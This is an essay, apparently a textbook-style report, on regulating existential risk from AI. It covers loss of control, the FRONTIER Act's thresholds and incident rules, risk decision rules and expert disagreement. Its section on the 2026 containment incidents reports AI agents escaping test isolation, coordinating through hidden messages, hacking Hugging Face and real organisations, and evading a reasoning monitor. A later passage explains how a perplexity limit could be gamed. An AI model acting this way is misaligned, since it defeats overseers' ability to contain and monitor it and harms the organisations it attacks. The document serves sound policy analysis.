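# Regulating Existential Risk from Advanced AI: Institutions, Expertise and Participation

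## What is an existential risk from AI, and why is it hard to regulate?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Nuclear war and asteroid strikes are familiar examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) might pose such a risk back to the early days of computing, to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Some industry leaders now share the concern. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who sees a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". In the same article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the companies' pursuit of superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence)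 to Russian roulette. Other experts consider such outcomes implausible, either because they expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Governments have to make policy while experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are.

### Existential, catastrophic and systemic risk

Existential risk is easily confused with two related terms. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm short of extinction, which US bills define by numbers of deaths or amounts of damage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, puts catastrophic and existential risks into a single category of widespread harms that are difficult to reverse. Systemic risk is the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models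 could cause, but Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of spreading AI through a whole society and economy, such as lost jobs.

The terms overlap because each describes a different property of the harm. "Catastrophic" refers to its size, "existential" to whether humanity could ever recover, and "systemic", in the EU sense, to its scale and the kind of model behind it. In September 2026, as IBTimes UK reported in *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a group of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, with losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be catastrophic, and systemic under the EU definition, but not existential, because people would rebuild. A pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI could be catastrophic without being existential, or it could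 be both. Bengio and colleagues name the marginalisation of humanity beside its extinction among the worst outcomes. A death toll would not capture marginalisation, since people could permanently lose their say over the future without anyone dying on the day it happened.

### Loss of control, autonomy and frontier models

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which guides developers on their duties under the AI Act, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess.

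Definitions of loss of control differ on how bad a situation must be to qualify. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A United Nations scientific panel set a lower bar in September 2026, counting any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to the Hindustan Times article *'Significant loss of control'*. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) addresses the complaint that no definition is precise enough to act on. One remedy is to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) describe a scale that grades cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the consequences). A case low on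 both is a "deviation". A severe case that people can still interrupt is "bounded" loss of control. A severe and lasting case is "strict" loss of control, the only kind that could be existential.

According to Bengio and colleagues, three conditions must coincide for an AI system to escape human control: it has the capability to undermine that control, it has a propensity to use that capability, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Autonomy, the extent to which a system plans and carries out tasks without a person directing each step, also matters. A chatbot's bad advice does nothing until somebody follows it, whereas an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, can do the damage itself. Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive loss of control, in which no system misbehaves but people delegate more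 and more decisions to systems whose workings they can no longer follow.

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws often identify them by the amount of computation used to train them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define them by capability alone and set no fixed threshold.

### The 2026 containment incidents

Until 2026, most of the evidence for loss of control came from laboratories. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 and rated the danger "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Their main criticism was that the studies were artificial, and none gave strong grounds for thinking that its results would carry over to the real world.

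In July 2026, OpenAI ran internal tests of its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to keep the models off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the isolation, left messages for one another in a shared software store, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. No human had directed any of this. Platformer, in *A big week for AI denialism*, called it the first publicly known case of an autonomous agent system designing and carrying out such an attack.

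Other disclosures followed within weeks. Anthropic searched its test records and, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), disclosed three intrusions into real organisations. In August it found a fourth that its first search had missed, and a much wider search after that found no others as serious. Containment failed in these cases because a simple misconfiguration left the test machines online while the instructions told the models that they were in a simulation. Meta also disclosed a testing incident, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that an agent had faked identities to plant malware, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026).

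Russell calls the OpenAI case a significant loss of control, but these incidents rank near the bottom in severity and persistence. Anthropic later assessed its four cases and found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and some drifted from their own assignments into gathering access for the group, but they were mainly searching for test answers. OpenAI stopped the activity once it understood what was happening. Extinction or permanent disempowerment would require a system that kept operating despite a determined effort by companies and governments to shut it down, and no incident in 2026 came close to testing whether a system could do so.

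Being fooled does not fully explain the models' behavior. Anthropic reran parts of the worst case, in which its Claude Mythos 5 model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and edited the record to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model mostly continued attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The OpenAI case raises a different concern, which is that people cannot stop what they have not noticed. Agents began using the improvised message board in May, and an internal team saw some of this late that month, but the alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. The incidents provide real-world evidence, which the laboratory studies could not, of a propensity to cross boundaries and enough skill to do so. How much either would grow in stronger systems remains an open question.

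### Four difficulties for a regulator

Safety regulators usually learn from accidents. After a plane crash, for example, investigators look for the cause and the rules are revised to reflect what they find. AI's everyday harms can be studied in a similar way. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a monitor of media reports that logged more than 4,600 incidents and hazards in the first eight months of 2026, including deepfake fraud and impersonation. But there is no record of an existential catastrophe from AI, and the first would come too late to learn from. Experiments can provide only some of the missing evidence. Nobody can responsibly let a model try to copy itself across the live internet to see whether it can be stopped, and Uuk and colleagues conclude that realistic evidence may be unobtainable for the most dangerous abilities. Loss of control will therefore tend to look less well proven than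 dangers with simpler causes, even where it is just as serious. Uuk and colleagues want regulators to allow for this without diverting resources from risks that have firmer evidence. Near misses are the best substitute for accidents, yet fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting and sharing them.

The second difficulty is that a handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge. Building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so almost no one else can replicate one independently, and Bengio and colleagues add that the public often never sees the companies' best systems. The model behind the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Two days after OpenAI admitted its involvement, its president, Greg Brockman, was still avoiding journalists'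 questions, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The full technical report took another five weeks. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reported that the organisations Anthropic's models entered had not detected the activity themselves. They might never have known about it if Anthropic had not run its own search.

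AI changes so quickly that what a regulator learns soon becomes outdated. Capabilities improve from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that apply above a certain amount of training computation. Developers have since found that they can improve a model's performance by using more computation when the model is in use, which such a threshold does not count. Bengio and colleagues' own assessment also dated quickly. In February 2026, using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that agents could not operate autonomously for long enough to make loss of control possible. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work, and one of them dates from January. Safety findings also become outdated as new models appear. In a simulated replica of its worst incident, Anthropic saw Claude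 Mythos 5 take severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%.

The other three difficulties are so pressing because existential harm is final. The law often lets people act first and pay afterwards if they injure someone, and the prospect of paying keeps them careful. After extinction, there would be nobody to sue or be sued, and no court to hear the case. Even a much smaller harm can exceed what those responsible could pay, which makes the threat of damages much weaker. Liability is unclear even for modest harms. Bengio and colleagues point out that responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins observed, in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the offence of hacking requires doing it knowingly, which is hard to apply when a company's software does it unasked.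 Recall is not a safe fallback either, because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot take them back.

These are reasons for a regulator to act before the harm occurs. But acting early on thin evidence can lock in rules that are ineffective or harmful. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". If the harm were reversible, a government could resolve the dilemma by waiting and correcting its mistakes.

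### Whose knowledge, and whose interests?

Nobody has all the knowledge that such decisions need, and the people who have most of it are not the only ones with something at stake. These are separate problems. Governance is interdisciplinary when it draws on several kinds of knowledge, such as computer science, law, economics and ethics. It is multi-stakeholder when the people with something at stake take part or are represented. A company could convene engineers, lawyers and philosophers, but if they were all its own employees, the process would be interdisciplinary without being multi-stakeholder. A ministry could consult a developer, a trade union and a consumer group and still lack interdisciplinary advice, because all their representatives might be software engineers.

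The *International AI Safety Report* involves both people with relevant expertise and people who represent interested groups. Its senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. Its reviewers include nominees of more than 30 countries, AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and civil society groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. The reviewers could comment but had no vote, because the independent writers kept full discretion over the text.

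For example, suppose a company wants to sell an agent that does serious harm in 30% of simulated runs, down from 80% for the old model. These results match Anthropic's.

An engineer would question how far the 30% figure applies to real systems, because Anthropic's newer models attacked only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. She would also check the safeguards. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour, but that another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model had written there that nothing was real.

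A lawyer would ask whether the company must report the result to anyone, and who pays if a customer's agent ends up in a hospital's network. The fall from 80 to 30 doesn't answer either question. An ethicist would also find it insufficient, and would ask what entitles the company to expose strangers to a danger they did not accept and may gain nothing from. The ethicist would weigh that against the loss to other people if a useful product is delayed.

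A patient at that hospital knows what a week without her medical records would mean, and she wants to know who would tell her if it happened. She may reject a risk that the three professionals find tolerable. Even without expertise, she has a claim to be heard because she is one of the people who would bear the harm.

### Who decides

Proposals differ in how much of such a decision they give to the state. Those that give it the least let companies sign voluntary agreements, such as the White House accord of September 2026, or write their own safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Governments could instead license private bodies, known as independent verification organizations, to assess whether a developer's risk controls are adequate. Under co-regulation, the law sets the duties, and companies and others help write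 the detailed rules. Legislatures can go further and impose safety standards, independent evaluation and incident reporting, all of which appear in current US proposals. Licensing would require a company to get official approval before it trains, uses or releases a model. The strictest option is prohibition, such as the permanent ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. Governments could also assign some of these tasks to an international body.

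## How can a law define a danger that has not yet happened?

A licensing office, a private verifier and a court would all need to know which companies and models a rule applies to before a catastrophe happens. Legislators therefore base rules on things that someone can check beforehand: how much computation went into a model, how much money its developer has, what the model can do, and which smaller accidents might come before a large one. Each of these is a proxy for the danger and can fail to match it.

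The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses nearly all of them. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It had not become law by early December, and Trahan was by then promoting a revised version.

### Computation

The bill covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 10^26 is a hundred million billion billion. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Utah legislators used the same threshold in a bill that died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

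A law that uses computation as its threshold can impose duties early, because a company knows how much computation a training run will need before anybody knows what the resulting model can do. Under the bill, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins training a model above the threshold.

The definition is weak because computation is only loosely connected to danger. Better methods let a developer reach the same ability with less training, and computation at the time of use, which already troubled regulators, does not count. Less obviously, a developer can have a large model write the training material for a small one, which then picks up much of the large model's skill. The definition does not mention the computation used to write this material, so the small model could stay under the threshold.

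The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) do count computation used to generate training data. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk, but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as its test results and number of users. The American bill relies on the threshold alone, so a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside the bill even if tests show that it can help design a pathogen.

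### Revenue and spending

A developer's revenue and spending are poor measures of how dangerous its models are, and legislators use them mainly to spare companies that could not afford the heaviest duties. The bill described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sorts frontier developers into tiers by their gross revenue and their spending on AI development, including the figures of affiliated companies. It recalculates these figures on the first day of every month, using the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

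| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department; report regularly on risks from internal use |
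| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organization |

For example, a developer might have $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over the 36 months, and a general-purpose model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It is a frontier developer because training the model took three times the computation threshold. It is also a very large one because its revenue is above $5 billion and its AI spending is above $10 billion, so every duty in the table applies.

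The company must publish a report on its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a model. It must tell the Commerce Department about any critical safety incident within 72 hours. It must also write and follow a safety framework, and pay an auditor with no financial stake in the company to check each year that it did. About every three months, it must send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally. At least every six months, a licensed verifier assesses whether all of this is adequate. Breaking these rules could cost the company up to $1 million per violation per day.

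The duties would take effect at different times. A company that is already this size when the bill passes would have a year to publish its framework. It would not have to retain a verifier until a year after the government has licensed the first one able to take on a client, so that deadline could easily fall two years after enactment.

Small changes to the example would greatly change the company's duties. If its revenue were $4.9 billion, it would drop to the middle tier and no longer need a verifier, although its model would be just as dangerous. If the largest model it had ever trained used 0.9 × 10^26 operations, it would have no duties under the bill.

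A more worrying case is a laboratory that spends $12 billion of its investors' money and sells nothing. A company must meet both money tests to leave the bottom tier, so without $50 million in revenue the laboratory stays there however much it spends. If it never releases a model, it does not have to publish a model report either, and its only remaining duty is to report incidents. A company that wanted to go straight to superintelligence without selling products would look a lot like this. The gap was wider in the June discussion draft that the bill grew out of, which put its main duties on companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

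The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, has a similar problem. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its two tests. The system must cost over $100 million in computing to train, and an operator that offers it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude even the most advanced system on the market during its first months, because a new system would have earned nothing the year before.

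### What the revision changes

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19. The main change, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), concerns preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The revision would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. On December 4, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) added in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Obernolte was not formally on the new bill and that it contained no binding federal safety standards.

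None of these accounts mentions a change to the figures for computation, money or harm. This is only weak evidence that the July definitions are unchanged, because a short news report could easily leave out such a change. This section uses the July figures.

### Harm

A harm threshold describes the event that the law is meant to prevent. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

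- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

This definition can take effect before anyone has died. The law uses computation and money to determine which companies have duties, and the harm threshold to determine what they must look for. A large developer must decide which of a model's abilities could lead to an event of this size, and test for them.

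The definition has some odd exclusions. Property does not include the value of shares, so a market crash would not count by itself. Much of the cost of the botnet that Dario Amodei warned of would be business lost while companies' systems were down, and a defence lawyer would surely argue that lost business is not lost property. The bill also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, including military uses, some of which are among the more plausible routes to a very large disaster.

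The EU defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale. This covers far more than the American definition, including harms that injure no one physically. It is also harder to apply because it has no numbers. An engineer can at least try to estimate whether a cyberattack could do $1 billion in damage, but has no such figure to use when judging effects on "society as a whole".

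### Incidents

The bill names four kinds of critical safety incident. One is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The other three can occur without anyone being hurt:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes to them, or their theft
- loss of control of the model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

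For existential risk these three are the useful ones, since the first would come too late.

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives does not define "loss of control". In the best-known case so far, agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI was able to stop them. OpenAI had therefore not lost control of them under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it had under the UN panel's looser one. If the bill had been in force, and assuming the model was above the computing threshold, OpenAI's lawyers could have used the strict definition to argue that there was nothing to report.

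Suppose they had accepted that there was. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If that happened with the alert on July 19, the report would have been due around July 22, eleven days after the break-in began. The message board that some staff had seen in May would probably not have started the 72 hours. A reporting rule like this one speeds up disclosure but does little to help developers detect incidents sooner.

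Deciding how to treat incidents during testing is also difficult. The deception trigger excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to produce it. This is sensible, because otherwise every safety test that successfully produced deception would count as a federal incident. The loss-of-control trigger has no such exception. The AI Kill Switch Act has a much broader one. As Broadband Breakfast points out, it counts only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems offered to third parties. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover that incident, which started inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

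### Capabilities, and the perplexity proposal

A law could instead regulate what a model can do. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as taking this approach, although the Act's tiers depend on computation and money. The Act addresses capability at a later stage, through a safety framework in which each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities, subject to minimum requirements from the Commerce Department.

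The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three House members, goes further. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, CAISI would need a numerical measure of capability.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Their metric, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

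To calculate it, a tester shows the model a passage one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word) and records the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) ).

If a model gives every correct word a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were guessing at random among four words. If the probability is one half, its perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

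A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a computation threshold because it accounts for more efficient training. If a developer finds a way to train a model to predict text better with the same amount of computation, the model's perplexity falls.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

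The second objection looks right. In most AI tests, a company has to build a better model to get the score it wants. Here it would want its model to look worse, which is much easier. Suppose a model gives each correct word a probability of one half. The company adds a final step that flattens the probabilities, so that the correct word is still the model's first choice but gets only one quarter. Perplexity doubles from 2 to 4, but a user who sees only the first choice notices no difference. An inspector with full access would catch this trick but might miss subtler ones.

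The objection about reinforcement learning may be more serious, because it doesn't require cheating. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model this way. The FRONTIER Act's measure is cruder, but it counts the computation that reinforcement learning uses. Kaplan works for Anthropic, a competitor that the limit would bind, but neither argument depends on trusting Anthropic's motives. Perplexity could still be useful as one measurement among several, but a law that used it as the only trigger would leave out the kind of training that produces capable agents.

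### Keeping definitions up to date

All of these numbers will become outdated, and Congress is slow to change them. Obernolte and Trahan split their June draft into 11 bills to get it through committee faster, but Saxena reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The usual solution is for Congress to set the law's purpose and leave the details to an official.

In the FRONTIER Act, that official is a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the rules for verifiers, and the criteria for when a modified model needs a new assessment. The framework requirements would then come up for review every year, and the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending every two years.

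However, the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds. Raising them protects small companies as large training runs become common. But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to take advances in efficiency into account. If training becomes more efficient, dangerous models will need less computation, and the threshold should come down. If somebody builds a dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, only Congress can bring it under the law. The EU lets the Commission raise or lower its threshold. It also defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so this standard rises automatically as the technology advances.

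A sunset clause makes part of a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Under the June draft, preemption of state law would have expired after three years unless renewed, so a deadlock in Congress would have given states their powers back. If the safety duties had been set to expire instead, deadlock would have left the companies unregulated.

Another option is to keep test methods out of the statute. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for letting competing verifiers develop their own methods. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if technology made its methods obsolete. Fathom is not neutral, but its argument is reasonable because safety tests have become outdated quickly.

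When a law takes effect matters as much as when it is reviewed. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills, but they see its timetable as its biggest problem because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. By then, the models its drafters had in mind will be several generations old.

### Does extinction count?

In a simple sense, the FRONTIER Act covers extinction even though it names only smaller harms, because its threshold of more than 50 deaths has no upper limit. A pandemic that killed everyone would qualify if a frontier model had given the relevant help, and so would a takeover by a system that had escaped its developer.

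The other conditions are harder to apply. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction at all. A developer could accept that its model might help with a cyberattack and test for that, but leave loss of control out of its framework, arguing that the evidence is too thin. It could cite Uuk and colleagues, who rated the danger "weakly plausible". After the incidents of 2026, that argument is harder to make about a model escaping its test environment, but a developer could still make it about a permanent escape.

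The bill also requires the harm to come from a single incident, which excludes passive loss of control, the gradual handover of decisions to AI systems. Even if people could never take those decisions back, no model would have evaded anyone's control and no single event would have caused the harm, so the bill could fail to cover an existential catastrophe. The EU's wording, which refers to society as a whole, could plausibly cover such a handover, though it is hard to say what a developer would test for.

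Even where the bill covers extinction, its definition puts a risk of 51 deaths in the same category as a risk of eight billion, with the same duties. The difference in size would matter only when verifiers decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and magnitude of each.

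## How much risk is acceptable, and who should decide?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Tests can inform that judgement but cannot settle it. Suppose tests established that a new model creates a one in a million chance each year of a pandemic that kills a million people. A researcher who expects the model to speed up drug discovery might accept that risk, while someone who will never use the model might refuse it. Both could read the data correctly and still disagree about what risks some people may impose on others for the sake of a benefit.

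People disagree about the facts of existential risk as well as about how much risk is acceptable, which makes it easy to pass off a value judgement as a technical finding. A company that calls its model "safe enough" is judging both how likely harm is and how much harm is tolerable, and only the first judgement is a matter for engineers.

### Three decision rules

In cost-benefit analysis, a regulator multiplies each possible harm by its probability, adds up the results, does the same for the benefits, and compares the totals. To put deaths and money on one scale, US agencies value a life at about $10 million (Jones, 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). This method has the advantage of counting the harm from delay, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a cure that a model would help develop. But it requires a probability for every harm, and in its simple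 form it ignores who gains and who gets hurt.

A fixed ceiling rules out any risk above a set level, however useful the activity. Under US guidance for airliners, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. A ceiling protects people who gain nothing from the activity, and the regulator does not have to put a price on the benefits. Aircraft engineers can show that they meet their ceiling because they have decades of failure records for engines and valves, but nobody has such records for AI systems that escape human control.

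The risks allowed under per-model ceilings also add up. If companies released 20 models a year, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing extinction, the combined risk would be about 2% a year and 18% over a decade. A regulator would have to cap the total risk and divide it among competitors.

Precaution puts the burden of proof on the developer. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter, which *Future Shock* quotes, argued that nobody should build powerful AI without first being sure that it would do good and that people could control its dangers. Under this rule uncertainty is a reason not to proceed, which suits irreversible harms. But no developer could satisfy a strict version of the rule, because nobody can prove that an unprecedented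 danger is absent. A regulator would still have to decide how much confidence is enough, which means deciding how much risk is acceptable.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making, in which analysts test each candidate policy against hundreds of plausible futures and look for policies that hold up in many of them, so they do not have to agree on which future is likely. This works well for measures such as emergency drills, which are worth having whether the risk is 10% or 0.001%. It helps less in deciding whether to release a model, because the right choice can depend on how high the risk is.

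### The FRONTIER Act's test

The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses a form of cost-benefit analysis. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both.

If a model has a 0.1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million. If the chance is 0.001%, the expected number is 80,000. The table applies the US value of $10 million to every life and assumes, for illustration, that the model's benefits are worth $5 trillion.

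| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected cost | Do $5 trillion of benefits outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | $800 trillion | No |
| 0.1% | 8 million | $80 trillion | No |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | $8 trillion | No |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | $0.8 trillion | Yes |

Whether the risk is acceptable depends on whether its probability is above or below about 1 in 16,000. No existing evaluation can distinguish a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100,000, so a verifier who approved this model would be taking a side in a dispute that the tests had not resolved.

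Expected deaths also leave out the loss of everything that would have come after an extinction. A 0.1% chance of extinction and the certain loss of 8 million people have the same expected death toll, but humanity would survive the second. Anyone who thinks this further loss makes extinction worse than the sum of the deaths needs to count it separately. The bill contains no instructions for verifiers on this.

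The bill's definitions also don't explain whose benefits count, or whether a company's profits are among them. Another weakness is that the test compares total benefits with total harm, while economists usually ask whether one more safeguard is worth its cost. Under the bill's wording, a model with $5 trillion in benefits and $4 trillion in expected harm would pass, even if spending another $10 billion on safety would halve the harm.

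The test has a limited role even within the bill. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes it as the standard for the verifiers of very large developers. To halt a model by emergency order, the Commerce Secretary would instead have to find that a catastrophic risk is present or impending.

### What experts believe, and why they disagree

A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the probability that AI will lead to existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) collects estimates ranging from about 0% (the computer scientist Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who both write on AI safety), with Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50%. Growiec and Prettner offer scenarios to match these estimates but decline to predict a figure themselves. Some of the spread arises because people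 define "doom" differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that it can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for reaching a number.

Estimates from famous people may not be typical. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 published AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Both figures are far above the 1 in 16,000 in the example, but a verifier could not use them directly because they concern AI as a whole, while the bill's test applies to one developer's models. Someone would have to decide how much of a 5% risk to attribute to a single release, which no survey has settled.

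*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk from AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, so the results measure attitudes, not probabilities. Of the participants, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which are consistent because a risk can be overstated and still warrant concern.

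The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first regard AI as a controllable tool. They believe future systems will have no goals of their own and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". People in the second regard AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% agreed with the statement about turning systems off, but only 15% did among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.

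Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from rejecting its premises, but the evidence for this is thin. Some 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. However, the correlation between knowing the concept and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. When Field gave respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, the changes in opinion were too small to establish any effect.

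The sample was small and people who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are weak evidence about the whole field. The two clusters are more useful to a regulator. If experts disagree because they picture different kinds of system, the average of their estimates describes a system that hardly any of them has in mind. It would be better to look for observations that could show which picture is more accurate. The pictures differ on whether people can always turn a system off, for example, and near misses like the Hugging Face break-in are direct evidence on that question.

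### Structured expert elicitation

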